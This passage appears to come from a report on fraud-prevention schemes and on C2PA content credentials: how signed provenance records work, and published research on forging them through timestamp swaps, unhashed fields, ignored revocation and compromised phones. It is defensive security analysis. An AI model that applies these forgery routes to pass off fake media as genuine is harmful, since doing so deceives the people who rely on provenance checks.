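Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs payment firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused all of the increase in international scams, and also prevented a similar share of scams not yet reported, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics believes the true benefit is probably larger because fraud would have grown without the rule, which is plausible, but nobody knows by how much.

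Victims are clearly better protected. PSR (2026) reports that firms refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible scams during the rule's first 18 months. Some firms had predicted that the rule would make customers careless. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution, but this is weak evidence against the prediction, because banks told Frontier Economics that it is hard to reject claims on that ground. Stronger evidence is that only 24% of consumers surveyed in January 2025 knew about the rule, so most were unlikely to take more risks because of it.

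### What the successes have in common

| Scheme | Who or what acts on the check | What happens if the check fails | Coverage | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate Transparency | The browser | The browser shows a warning page | Nearly all public websites | A CA can lose its business, though victims also suffer |
| Extended validation | The website visitor | Nothing | A minority of websites | Mostly the victim or the bank |
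| STIR/SHAKEN | The recipient's phone company | The call usually still rings | About 42% of calls in one sample | Mostly the victim |
| Payee-name checks | The customer, after a warning | The customer can still pay | Most domestic transfers in Britain | Mostly the customer, without a refund rule |
| British refund rule | The banks | The banks refund the victim | Most domestic consumer scams | The sending and receiving banks |

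**Enforcement by machine** helps but does not seem essential. Certificate Transparency and security keys work without the user's attention, while EV depended on it and failed. With payee-name checks, software compares the names and a person decides what to do, and the checks still seem to have reduced redirection scams. Unlike the EV display, the warning appears when something is wrong, just before the customer pays, and describes the problem. That advantage will shrink if one transfer in seven continues to produce a warning.

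When failing a check has consequences by default, honest participants have a reason to fix their mistakes. A certificate authority that forgets to log a certificate soon hears from customers whose websites have stopped working. But if a phone company's old equipment drops a signature, the call still goes through, so its customers have no reason to complain.

Rejecting calls or certificates that lack proof of origin or logging is practical only once nearly all of them have it. Blocking every unsigned call today would stop about 58% of the calls in TransNexus's sample, most of them probably legitimate. Chrome avoided this problem by requiring receipts only for certificates issued after April 2018. Older certificates worked until they expired, which took about three years at most. To sign every call, phone companies would have to replace equipment, and smaller ones gain little from doing so.

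The British refund rule is the best evidence that putting losses on whoever can fix the fault helps. Receiving banks could already close criminals' accounts before 2024, but many tried harder to do so once they had to share the losses. DigiNotar shows that the threat of a loss is not always enough. A breach could ruin the company, but it neglected basic security and then hid the attack. The threat works better if outsiders can detect the fault, which the public logs now make easier.

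It is hard to say how much each condition matters. EV met none of the four, so its failure does not show which one was decisive. The refund rule came after name checks were widespread, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. The condition about losses also leaves out online platforms and phone companies. According to Business Quarter, 58% of British authorised payment scams in the first half of 2026 began online and 16% over phone networks, but the refund rule makes only payment firms pay.

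Certificate Transparency also had the advantage that a few companies could impose it. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla make the browsers that most people use, and a CA can sell almost no certificates if those browsers reject them. These companies could therefore set a deadline without waiting for a law or for thousands of firms to agree. The same power lets them put a CA out of business without a court hearing. No company has comparable power over phone calls or invoices, although a large buyer could refuse to pay unsigned invoices.

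## How content credentials work

A content credential is a signed record of where a photograph, video or document came from and what people or software have done to it. It uses the technology behind website certificates and is normally stored inside the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes the technical standard, which is also known as C2PA.

### Where the standard came from

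The standard grew out of two projects. Microsoft and the BBC wanted Project Origin to let readers confirm that a news report came from its publisher and that nobody had altered it on the way. The Content Authenticity Initiative promotes provenance data more generally. Adobe, The New York Times and Twitter founded it in November 2019, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards body.

In February 2021 Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft, the chip companies Arm and Intel, and the photo verification firm Truepic set up C2PA to write a common standard. C2PA released the first version in January 2022. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok in July 2026. The first consumer camera to support the standard was a Leica released in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Many AI image generators now also attach content credentials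 to show that a picture is synthetic.

C2PA (2026) published version 2.3 of its specification in January, adding support for live video and plain text. Its *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists 2.4 as the current version. The specification has entered a fast-track process at ISO, the international standards body, according to ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*.

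### In the camera

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a fire at a port warehouse, using a camera that supports content credentials.

1. The camera writes a set of statements, which the standard calls assertions. One records that the camera created the file by photographing a scene. Others give the camera model, the time and, if the photographer allows it, the location. The camera also adds a thumbnail, a small copy of the picture.
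2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds this as another assertion.
3. It computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a document called the claim.
4. It signs the claim with its private key.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and embeds this in the image file.

These layers make the file hard to alter unnoticed. If a forger repaints part of the picture, the picture no longer matches the hash in the manifest. If the forger replaces that hash, the assertion that contains it no longer matches the claim. If the forger also changes the claim to match, the signature fails, and making a new signature requires the camera's private key.

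A manifest inside a file cannot contain a hash of the whole file, because adding the hash would change the file. The camera therefore reserves space for the manifest, hashes the rest of the file, and then writes the manifest into the reserved space. The standard also lets tools leave other parts out of the hash, such as older kinds of metadata. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) calls the resulting protection "weak file integrity", because a validator can detect changes only to the parts that the hash covers.

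The signature normally identifies the camera or its maker, not the photographer. Since version 2.0, C2PA's own list of trusted issuers has covered certificates for hardware and software, not for people. If the photographer types in a caption, the camera should list it among the statements that the signer does not vouch for. Photographers and newspapers can sign under their own names by adding an "identity assertion", which carries a separate signature. CAWG's *Identity Assertion* defines how this works.

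A manifest without a trusted timestamp stops being valid when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the camera sends a hash based on its signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs the result. The authority never sees the picture. If the camera's certificate expires in December 2026, a reader in 2036 can still confirm that the camera signed the picture before the certificate expired.

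The timestamp proves that the signature existed by a certain time, but not that the fire happened then. A camera without an internet connection cannot get a timestamp immediately, but other software can add one later. In the meantime, the camera can record the time from its own clock, although a validator will not use that time to decide whether the certificate was in date.

### In the editing software

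The newspaper's picture editor crops the photograph and brightens it. The editing program copies the camera's manifest into the new file and adds a manifest of its own, which cites the camera's. A simplified version might look like this:

```
MANIFEST MADE BY THE EDITING PROGRAM

Assertions
  Actions:     opened, cropped, brightened
  Ingredient:  camera's manifest (hash 7c1e...)
  Thumbnail:   small copy of the edited picture
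  File hash:   a94f... (leaves out the manifests)

Claim
  Made by:     Example Photo Editor 2.0
  Contents:    a hash of each assertion above

Signature
  Signed by:   Example Software Ltd
  Certificate: issued by Example CA
  Timestamp:   March 3, 2026, 10:42 UTC
```

The standard uses "ingredient" to mean an earlier file that went into a new one, so a collage would have several. The hash beside the ingredient ties the new manifest to that camera record, so nobody can substitute a different history without invalidating the editing program's signature.

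The hash in the camera's manifest was computed from the original picture, so it does not match the cropped one. A validator can compare the file only with the hash in the newest manifest. Anyone who has only the cropped version therefore has to trust that the editing program checked the original properly before changing it.

If the picture editor used an AI tool to remove a lamp post, the program could record that edit as AI-assisted and mark the affected area. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) also describes a newer assertion that can identify the AI model and the degree of human oversight. But a validator cannot detect an edit that an earlier tool did not record.

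The newspaper may want to hide where the photographer was standing. The program can delete the camera's assertion about location, as long as it records the deletion. The camera's signature remains valid because it covers the list of hashes in the claim, not the assertions themselves. The rules forbid deleting the record of edits or the hash of the file.

### On the website

The newspaper's publishing system shrinks the picture to fit the page and adds another manifest, which records the resizing and cites the editing program's manifest. It can also add a caption and rights information, using an extension that IPTC, a standards body for the news media, recommends to publishers. If the system had added information without changing the picture, it could have used a shorter "update manifest", which needs no new file hash.

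A reader can then click an icon on the picture, if the website provides one, or upload the file to a verification site. The validator works through the following checks:

1. It finds the newest manifest in the file.
2. It tests the signature on the claim, using the public key in the signer's certificate.
3. It checks the timestamp, and whether the certificate was in date and not revoked.
4. It looks for the certificate's issuer on its trust list.
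5. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim.
6. It checks the ingredients, including the manifests from the editing program and the camera.
7. It hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the newest manifest.

The standard defines three grades of manifest. A *well-formed* manifest follows the rules for its contents. A *valid* one also has a working signature and a certificate that was in date and not revoked. A *trusted* one is valid, and its signer's certificate traces back to an issuer that the validator accepts.

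Readers can easily miss the difference between "valid" and "trusted". A forger could set up a private certificate authority, issue a certificate in a famous camera maker's name, and produce a manifest that is valid but not trusted. The word "valid" alone therefore gives readers little reason to believe the name beside it.

### The trust list, conformance and security levels

C2PA keeps one trust list for the authorities that issue signing certificates and another for timestamp authorities. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the issuers on the signing list supply certificates to products that have passed C2PA's conformance programme. Validators can add other lists and can let users keep a private address book of signers they trust.

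The conformance programme began on June 4, 2025, and covers validators, certificate authorities and tools that create credentials. By May 14, 2026, it had passed 54 products from 31 companies, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. A company can use the standard without joining, but validators that rely on C2PA's list may not trust the company's signatures.

Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) explains that companies in the programme's first phase had to declare for themselves that they met the requirements, because audits were complex and C2PA wanted to start quickly. C2PA tells buyers that the programme gives them an independent signal that a product works correctly, which seems generous for these early entries. Applicants do have to describe how their products create, store and protect signing keys, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's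 *C2PA conformance program*.

The programme has two security levels. Level 1 is more flexible, while level 2 requires stricter controls, including protection built into hardware, according to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from a company that sells certificates. Level 2 requires hardware protection because malicious software can copy a key from a phone's ordinary memory much more easily than from a chip designed never to release it.

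Young and colleagues write that, as of version 2.3, the programme defines and enforces security levels for signing certificates. This allows a validator to distinguish a picture signed inside a secure chip from one signed by an ordinary app. Both levels have existed since the programme's launch, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Young and colleagues leave open how to show the difference to the public. If a website displays the same badge for both levels, its readers cannot tell them apart.

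### What a valid credential does and does not establish

A valid credential shows that the holder of a particular key signed the manifest, and that the protected parts of the manifest and the file have not changed since. If the credential is also trusted, an issuer on the validator's list has linked that key to a named signer. This assumes that nobody has stolen the key and that the software works properly, but both assumptions have failed in past attacks.

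A valid content credential does not prove that the fire happened or that the caption is true. The photographer could have staged the fire or photographed an image of one on a high-quality screen. In either case, the camera would correctly record that it had captured a scene. The caption might name the wrong port, and the newspaper's signature would show only that the newspaper had published that caption.

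C2PA's guiding principles rule out judging whether provenance data is good or bad, and limit the standard to checking that the data belongs to the file, is correctly formed and has not been tampered with. Young and colleagues add that readers' belief in the content has to depend on how much they trust the signer. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* argues that promotional material and some of the standard's advocates have nevertheless overstated what the technology can do.

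A credential can still expose some lies. If a supplier passes off an old warehouse photograph as this month's stock, a trusted timestamp shows the photograph's minimum age. But if the supplier strips the credential before sending the picture, the hospital learns only that it is missing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent". Honest people also send pictures without credentials, often because a website has removed the credentials.

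### When a platform strips the metadata

Suppose a reader posts the newspaper's picture on a social network. The network compresses it and discards the manifest. The picture looks the same, but a validator reports that it has no content credentials. Even if the network had kept the manifest, the compressed picture would no longer match the file hash, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. To keep the credential valid, the network would have to add its own manifest recording the compression.

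A watermark can lead back to the lost manifest.

1. Before publishing the picture, the newspaper's software makes tiny changes to many of its pixels. People cannot see them, but a decoder can read them as an identification number.
2. The software stores a copy of the manifest in an online database under that number.
3. When someone checks the compressed picture, the decoder reads the number and retrieves the manifest.

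Fingerprints can also link a picture to its manifest, but without changing the picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to 64 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square lighter than average and 0 for each darker one. Compression might change one or two digits, whereas an unrelated picture would typically differ in about 32. A service could store the fingerprint with the manifest and treat two pictures as a match if their fingerprints differ in at most five digits.

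This produces occasional false matches. If the digits were random, about one in 220 searches of 10 billion stored pictures would find a false match. Errors would be more common in practice, because real pictures share features such as a bright sky above darker ground. Young and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review possible matches, which makes fingerprints expensive to use at scale. They consider fingerprints useful for forensic work but not for giving the public highly reliable answers.

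A manifest recovered by either method still has a valid signature, but its file hash doesn't match the compressed copy. Finding the manifest this way suggests that the copy came from the signed picture, but doesn't prove that nobody has retouched it. The reader can compare the copy with the thumbnail in the manifest, although the thumbnail may be too small to show a changed number plate.

| Method | What a match shows | What it survives | How someone could forge it |
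|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Who signed the file, and that the protected parts have not changed since | Exact copying, but not screenshots, compression or deliberate removal | Steal a signing key, or get a trusted product to sign something false |
| Watermark | The content carries a particular hidden mark, which may point to a stored manifest | Usually compression and resizing, often screenshots, but not a skilled attempt at removal | Copy the mark onto other content |
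| Fingerprint | The content closely resembles something in a database | Compression and small edits, because there is no added data to strip | Adjust other content until its fingerprint matches |

Signed metadata gives the most exact information about a file's origin but is the easiest to lose, so C2PA recommends combining it with a watermark and a fingerprint, which it calls a "durable" content credential. Young and colleagues favour signed metadata with a watermark for most public uses. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a disagreement between the two gives a reviewer a reason to investigate. For example, if a picture's watermark links to a record of an AI image but its signed metadata lists a camera as the source, at least one of them is wrong.

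### Which files can carry a credential

The standard covers the most common image, video and audio formats, including JPEG, PNG, MP4, MP3 and WAV, as well as PDFs, Office documents and fonts. Software can store the manifest separately for formats that have no room for it, such as the old BMP image format. For live video, software can sign the broadcast in short segments, so viewers can check it before it ends.

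Plain text has no obvious place for a manifest, so version 2.3 of the C2PA specification allows software to write it as a string of invisible characters within the text. A validator can then detect a changed word, but a retyped copy won't contain the manifest.

A supplier could attach a content credential to a PDF invoice. PDFs have long supported digital signatures, so the credential would mainly add a history of edits. The hospital would still need to check who signed the invoice. A certificate on C2PA's list might show only which program produced it, and a criminal can use the same program. To connect the invoice to the supplier, the hospital would need an identity assertion from the supplier, or would need to confirm the supplier's own certificate through a separate channel and add it to its address book.

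## How content credentials fail under attack

The most thorough security test of content credentials so far is *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which Enis Golaszewski and ten co-authors published in April 2026. Most of them work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. They call C2PA a promising idea but advise against relying on it yet for financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence.

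One co-author works for the US National Security Agency (NSA), but that does not make the verdict the agency's. In earlier guidance written with allied agencies, NSA (2025) presented content credentials as a way to trace a file's source and editing history. Another co-author, Neal Krawetz, develops image forensics software and has been evaluating C2PA since 2021, according to UMBC (2026).

### Five security goals

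The UMBC team tested C2PA against five goals:

1. *Claim integrity.* Validators detect any tampering with the credential.
2. *Weak file integrity.* Validators detect changes to the parts of the file that the hash covers.
3. *Timestamp agreement.* The validator and the camera or program that signed the file agree on the timestamp.
4. *Validator consistency.* Validators that use the same version of the standard and the same trust lists reach the same verdict.
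5. *Strong file integrity.* Validators detect changes to any part of the file.

C2PA claims to meet only the first two of the five goals, but the team argues that any provenance system needs all five. The team carried out the first formal-methods analysis of C2PA, using mathematical models to look for ways an attacker could break the protocol, and concluded that it fails all five goals.

This is less serious for an honestly signed photograph, because the hash still fails to match if a forger repaints part of it. The failures come from C2PA's rules about keys, dates and exceptions, and the team did not break the underlying cryptography. One lax rule is enough to defeat all five goals, because a person with a stolen key can sign anything.

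### Revoked certificates that still pass

C2PA lets validators skip the revocation check, so a forger may be able to keep using a key after the issuer revokes its certificate.

Nikon added content credentials to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. Within about a week, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera would sign a picture made by combining several images, even if one came from a camera without credentials. Adam Horshack, who found the flaw, used it to get a valid Nikon signature on an AI image. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported that Nikon paused the service and said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, which would include those of honest photographers.

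Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When the UMBC team checked the AI image months later, Adobe's validator still reported the signature as valid. Another validator marked it invalid, but neither showed that the certificate had been revoked.

C2PA made the check optional for privacy reasons. The only method it allows is for the validator to look up one certificate at a time, which can reveal to the certificate authority that someone is viewing a file from a particular signer. NCC Group's *privacy and security challenges of content provenance and authenticity systems* lists this kind of "verification beaconing" among the weaknesses that matter for journalists and activists.

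The UMBC team points out that C2PA forbids a more private method, in which validators download a list of all revoked certificates and search it themselves. A list of 100,000 certificates, at roughly 40 bytes each, would take up about 4 megabytes, about the size of one phone photograph. Privacy is therefore a poor reason to skip the revocation check, since C2PA could better protect privacy by allowing this method.

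### Dates and places that a forger can change

The camera's signature doesn't cover the timestamp, which an outside authority adds afterwards, so someone can replace the timestamp without invalidating the signature. The UMBC team changed the timestamp on a signed picture, and validators displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

An honest authority stamps only the current time, so replacing a file's timestamp with one from such an authority makes the file look newer. A supplier could use this to pass off an old warehouse photograph as recent. The team suggests putting a signed timestamp among the manifest's assertions, where the camera's signature would protect it.

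A forger can also change the parts of a file that the hash leaves out. C2PA allows these exclusions so that people can remove private details later. Google's Pixel 10 Pro left the GPS location out of the hash. Researchers changed the GPS location of a photograph, and a validator that had passed C2PA's conformance programme displayed the false location without a warning.

The Pixel left a small gap for a legitimate reason, but a dishonest signer can leave a much larger one. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) presents a picture of a lottery ticket with the winning numbers and a genuine timestamp from hours before the draw. Buchanan, a security researcher, had signed the file so that the picture could still be edited, then added the numbers after the draw. None of the validators he could find flagged anything unusual. A fraudster could use the same weakness to make a forged delivery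 photograph look older than it is.

Validators could easily reject the largest gaps, but changing even a small part of a file can sometimes alter the whole picture. C2PA can't ban all gaps, because a signature can't cover the checksums that software must correct in some formats after signing. Buchanan recommends that C2PA specify which parts of each format a hash may leave out, and require validators to enforce the list.

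### Disagreement and expiry

The UMBC team found validators that gave opposite verdicts on the same file, including on whether AI had generated it. A forger can therefore direct a victim to whichever validator accepts the fake. The team blames the disagreement on missing information, such as the version of the standard that a manifest follows, and on rules that leave validators too much freedom. The conformance programme does not correct this, because it sets no security requirements for validators and does not examine their source code.

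Genuine files can also stop passing verification. In a content credentials pilot by Arizona's secretary of state, one image passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. According to C2PA's security guidance, manifests could remain valid indefinitely, even after a certificate expired. American law requires officials to keep some election records for 22 months and lenders to keep some financial records for 25 months.

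The *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* study examined version 2.2 of the standard and an early version of the conformance programme. Version 2.3, released in January 2026, included some of the team's suggestions, as did the Pixel 10 Pro. The team says version 2.4, released in April, addressed none of its concerns. C2PA does not appear to have published a detailed reply. Buchanan's lottery ticket shows that the problem with unprotected parts still existed in October.

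### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

An AI image can carry both a valid manifest that does not mention AI and a watermark that identifies it as AI-generated. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, a March 2026 paper by Alexander Nemecek and colleagues, sorts files into four groups by these two signals.

| | No AI watermark found | AI watermark found |
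|---|---|---|
| No valid manifest | No evidence either way | Evidence of AI, but no signed history |
| Valid manifest | Consistent with a genuine signed file | Honest label if the manifest discloses AI, contradiction if it does not |

The researchers generated 500 AI images and added a watermark developed by Meta. They signed one set of copies with a manifest that disclosed the use of AI and another with a manifest that recorded only an ordinary edit. A public validator correctly described an image from the first set as AI-generated, but described its copy from the second set as edited by a person. The validator warned only that it did not recognise the certificate's issuer, because the researchers had made the certificate themselves.

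C2PA's implementation guidance calls for a source type on newly created content, so the paper slightly overstates the gap when it says that the standard does not require signers to disclose AI. But a program that opens an existing picture may have no information about its origin, and it does not have to check for a watermark before signing.

The proposed remedy is to check both signals together. The researchers tested this on seven versions of each of the 500 images, and the check classified all 3,500 files correctly. The signals contradicted each other in 2,000 of the files, 1,500 of which had first been compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. The detector looked for a 256-bit code and counted a watermark as present if at least 75% of the bits matched. Unmarked images matched about 50% of the bits on average, as expected by chance, while the lowest match among the altered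 images was 90%.

The perfect score is weak evidence of how well the check would work in general use. The researchers had added the watermark themselves and knew which one to look for. By contrast, the public checker that Google launched in October 2026 recognises only media made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). The test also included no photographs from real cameras, so it could not measure how often the check would wrongly flag a genuine one.

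No one in the test tried to remove the watermark, either. A forger who does so, or who uses an AI model that doesn't add one, can produce a fake with a valid manifest and no watermark, and the joint check would treat it as genuine. The check is still worth adding because it takes few resources and would catch careless forgers and honest mistakes.

### Making real pictures look fake

Watermark checks can also cast doubt on real photographs. Full Fact (2026) found that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool. An attacker could try to produce the same result deliberately to discredit a photograph, though nobody had attacked the detector in this case.

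Young and colleagues describe how such a "reversal" attack could work without breaking any cryptography. Suppose the owner of a burned port warehouse wants to deny the fire. He takes a newspaper's genuine photograph and uses an AI tool to alter the sky slightly. The tool correctly records that AI edited the picture. If a website reduces that record to a label such as "AI-modified", readers may conclude that AI invented the fire.

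A better display would show the original thumbnail and mark the area that changed, so readers could see the edit was trivial. The newspaper can also publish its original signed file, which the owner's copy does not affect. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that real media is fake, but it does not help a witness whose phone never signed the picture.

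An attacker can also sign an AI image with a stolen certificate and claim that a camera took it. A validator can reject that image only if somebody has reported the theft and the validator checks an up-to-date list of revoked certificates.

### Showing only high-confidence results

Young and colleagues looked for the situations in which a validator could be sure of its answer. They considered each possible result of checking the manifest, watermark and fingerprint, and arrived at 60 combinations. Only 20 gave high confidence, and all of these involved one of two situations:

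- The file contains a valid manifest from a trusted signer, and its hash matches the file.
- The file has lost its manifest, but a watermark leads to a stored copy whose hash matches the file.

Both depend on an exact match, so a watermark alone is not enough. A copy that a social network has compressed does not match, even if its watermark leads to the right manifest.

Young and colleagues therefore suggest that public tools might show only high-confidence results and leave weaker clues to investigators, who can weigh them against other evidence. This would prevent many misleading labels, including those based on watermarks alone. But many genuine pictures would get no result, and readers might come to distrust them. They acknowledge this danger, especially for footage of human rights abuses, and say that tools may later need to indicate when a file's origin cannot be established.

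Restricting access to watermark detectors also helps because an attacker with a public detector can keep altering an image and checking it until the detector no longer finds the watermark. Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before anyone makes a detector public.

### Why cameras are harder to secure than data centres

High confidence in a file's history also depends on where the file was signed. When an AI company generates and signs a picture in its own data centre, its staff control the software and have good reason to make sure it labels pictures accurately. The owner of a camera or laptop controls the device and may be the forger. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline devices cannot provide high-confidence results. Content credentials are therefore most reliable for AI images from companies that label them honestly, and less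 reliable for the real photographs that people most need to prove genuine.

Keeping a signing key inside a security chip doesn't by itself prevent misuse, because the chip can still sign whatever the device's software sends. In January 2026, Young and colleagues at Microsoft, which helped found C2PA and is a large cloud provider, thought this problem was relatively manageable on phones, because phones can detect many attempts to take over their operating systems.

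*C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, 2026), published in August, includes an AI image that C2PA validators accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has C2PA's highest security rating. Buchanan had taken control of a phone, its checks failed to detect this, and its chip signed the fake. YouTube also labelled a fake video of his "captured with a camera". The label later disappeared, apparently because Google removed it.

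Google can fix software flaws, but Buchanan says that AI is helping people find them faster than Google can release updates. He first used a cheap attack on the phone's hardware, and updates mostly cannot fix hardware flaws. A security update did block the attack on one Samsung model, so some phones are better protected than others. Still, a forger needs only one vulnerable phone and can buy it second-hand.

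Apple announced a different design, called Reference Image, for the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. Apple (2026) criticises C2PA-based systems for adding provenance after the camera has captured the picture, which leaves every later step open to attack. In Apple's optional mode:

1. The image sensor signs the raw pixels with its own key before they leave the sensor.
2. The phone's security chip signs details such as the zoom and exposure.
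3. The phone includes the latest timestamp it received before the picture, and requests another afterwards.
4. If the photographer wants a reference image, Apple's servers check the signatures, do the minimum processing needed to make the picture viewable, and sign the result.

Malicious software on the phone should therefore be unable to get a signature for a picture that the sensor did not capture. The two timestamps also set the earliest and latest times the picture could have been taken, whereas an ordinary C2PA timestamp sets only the latest. If the phone received one at 2:05 and the next at 2:13, someone took the picture between those times. The earlier timestamps arrive every 15 minutes on average, according to Apple's description quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026). Apple can revoke a single photograph or every photograph from one sensor.

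Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, calls the feature the most reliable capture method yet. Gregory has spent more than a decade working on trustworthy cameras for human rights groups, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Every reference image carries the same Apple signature, so it does not identify the photographer or link two pictures to one phone. In exchange, everyone has to trust Apple's servers.

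### A genuine camera and a false scene

A camera with secure keys can still sign a false picture if it receives false input. In *Signing Right Away*, Jang (2025) explains that most devices neither encrypt nor authenticate the data sent from the image sensor to the processor. An attacker can replace that data with a fake video, which the device then signs as its own recording. Jang's design would make the sensor and processor verify each other's identity, reject altered or repeated frames, and sign the picture in a protected part of the processor. Apple's design closes the same gap by signing at the sensor.

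Neither design stops someone from photographing a screen. Developers quickly raised this objection to Apple's system, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple's servers check whether the raw data appears to come from a real sensor, but Gregory notes that the company has not said whether they also look for pictures of screens. Before the launch, Buchanan predicted that Apple's control of both hardware and software might push attackers towards this method.

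A depth sensor could help tell a flat screen from a real street, but it would not expose a staged fire.

### Replacing the signature algorithms

Content credentials also depend on signature algorithms that may become insecure while the signed pictures are still around. A large enough quantum computer could work out a camera's private key from its public key, and a forger could then sign new pictures as if that camera had taken them.

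In early December 2026, US officials urged organisations to move faster to quantum-resistant cryptography because of unpublished discoveries about current cryptography. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". There is still time to replace the algorithms, but cameras sold today may be in use for a decade.

New pictures are easier to protect. A signature under one of the new American standards takes up about 2,400 bytes, compared with 64 for a common older type, but the difference hardly matters in a photograph of several megabytes. However, some older cameras may have security chips that cannot run the new algorithms. Apple's approach has an advantage here because its servers add the final signature. Gregory says Apple built that signature to stay secure for decades.

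Old pictures need protection before the algorithms that secure their signatures and timestamps fail. After that, a forger could fake both the camera's signature and the timestamp authority's, and date a new picture to 2026. A newspaper could protect its archive by obtaining a new timestamp with a stronger algorithm beforehand. A single timestamp could cover every picture if the newspaper first combined their hashes into one, as certificate logs do.

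### Which faults can be repaired

| Fault | Can C2PA or its members repair it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Validators ignore revocation | Yes | A mandatory check that protects privacy |
| A forger can replace the timestamp | Yes | A signed time inside the manifest |
| Hashes leave out parts of the file | Mostly | A strict list of permitted gaps for each format |
| Validators disagree | Mostly | Clearer rules and independent tests |
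| Credentials expire or algorithms become weak | Mostly | New timestamps before the old protection fails |
| The manifest hides AI use | Partly | A joint check, which fails if there is no watermark |
| An AI edit discredits a real picture | Partly | A display that shows what changed |
| A compromised device signs a fake | Partly | New hardware, though old devices will stay in use |
| A camera records a false scene, or a signer lies | No | Evidence from outside the file |

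The first four repairs mainly require C2PA to write stricter rules and enforce them. It could require the revocation check in its conformance programme, much as browsers required public logging before they would accept website certificates. But browsers could put a careless certificate authority out of business, while a validator that accepts a forgery currently loses very little.

The device problem will take longer to fix and will probably never disappear. Better hardware makes forgery harder, which may be enough when little is at stake. An insurer could reasonably accept a signed phone photograph for a £300 claim, since few people would take over a phone's operating system for that sum, but it should still send someone to inspect a £3 million warehouse fire.

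## How widely content credentials are used and what the law requires

An insurer that wants a signed photograph of a burst pipe needs a customer whose phone signs pictures and a claims website that keeps the signature. A press photograph has further to travel. It may pass through a camera, an editing program, a publishing system and a social network, and its content credential has to survive all four to reach a viewer. Suppose that 10% of press photographs come from cameras that sign, that 50% of editing programs keep the credential, that 20% of publishers do, and that 30% of platforms show it. If the stages are independent, the share that reaches viewers with a credential is

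0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.003, or 0.3%.

These percentages are invented, but they show why no industry can fix the problem alone. Even if every camera signed its pictures, the share would be only 3%.

### Cameras and phones

Makers of professional equipment are furthest ahead in adopting content credentials. Leica, Nikon and Sony have sold cameras that sign photographs, and in 2025 Sony released the first camcorder that signs video. Phones take far more pictures, but few phones sign them. Google's Pixel 10 signs ordinary photographs, while Apple's Reference Image is optional and uses a different system. Samsung adopted the C2PA standard for its Galaxy S25 but added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, according to PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*. PetaPixel called this backward because it is much easier to prove that a photograph is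 unchanged than to prove that one is fake.

Camera makers do not publish how many signed photographs their customers take. The closest substitute comes from FotoForensics, a website where people upload pictures for analysis. Goedecke, a software engineer who wants regulation to speed up adoption, reports that about 600 of the 900,000 images the site processes each year are signed, or 0.07%, and that nearly all of those are AI-generated. People tend to upload pictures they doubt, often after a social network has removed the metadata, so the figure reflects how many credentials survive online more than how many cameras create them.

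### AI image generators

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) of Maastricht University ran the most careful audit of generators in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*. They tested 50 image generators that they found through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They made at least two images with each, one of "A PhD student" and one an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files and the companies' documentation for machine-readable marks.

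They found marking they describe as adequate in 19 of the 50 systems (38%). That description is slightly generous, since five of the 19 marked only some of their images. Without those five, the share is 28%. Only five systems used C2PA. Most of the others relied on unsigned metadata, which anyone can delete or rewrite, or on invisible watermarks.

The audit counts an obscure phone app and ChatGPT as one system each, so it cannot show what share of AI images carry a mark. That share is probably well above 38%, because eight of the ten companies that ran their own models in their own apps marked the output. Marks often disappeared when another developer built an app on the same model. The audit was also done before marking became compulsory in Europe, and some of these companies have probably changed their practice since.

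### Newsrooms and governments

Very few images on websites have content credentials. IPTC, the news media's standards body, runs a crawler called Metawatch that downloads images, mainly from news sites, and checks their metadata. By July 1, 2026, according to IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%) had a manifest. Thirteen of the manifests were valid. Of the other two images, one had changed after signing and one had an expired certificate. Four of the 15 images were on IPTC's own website. OpenAI had signed six, and no camera maker was listed as a signer.

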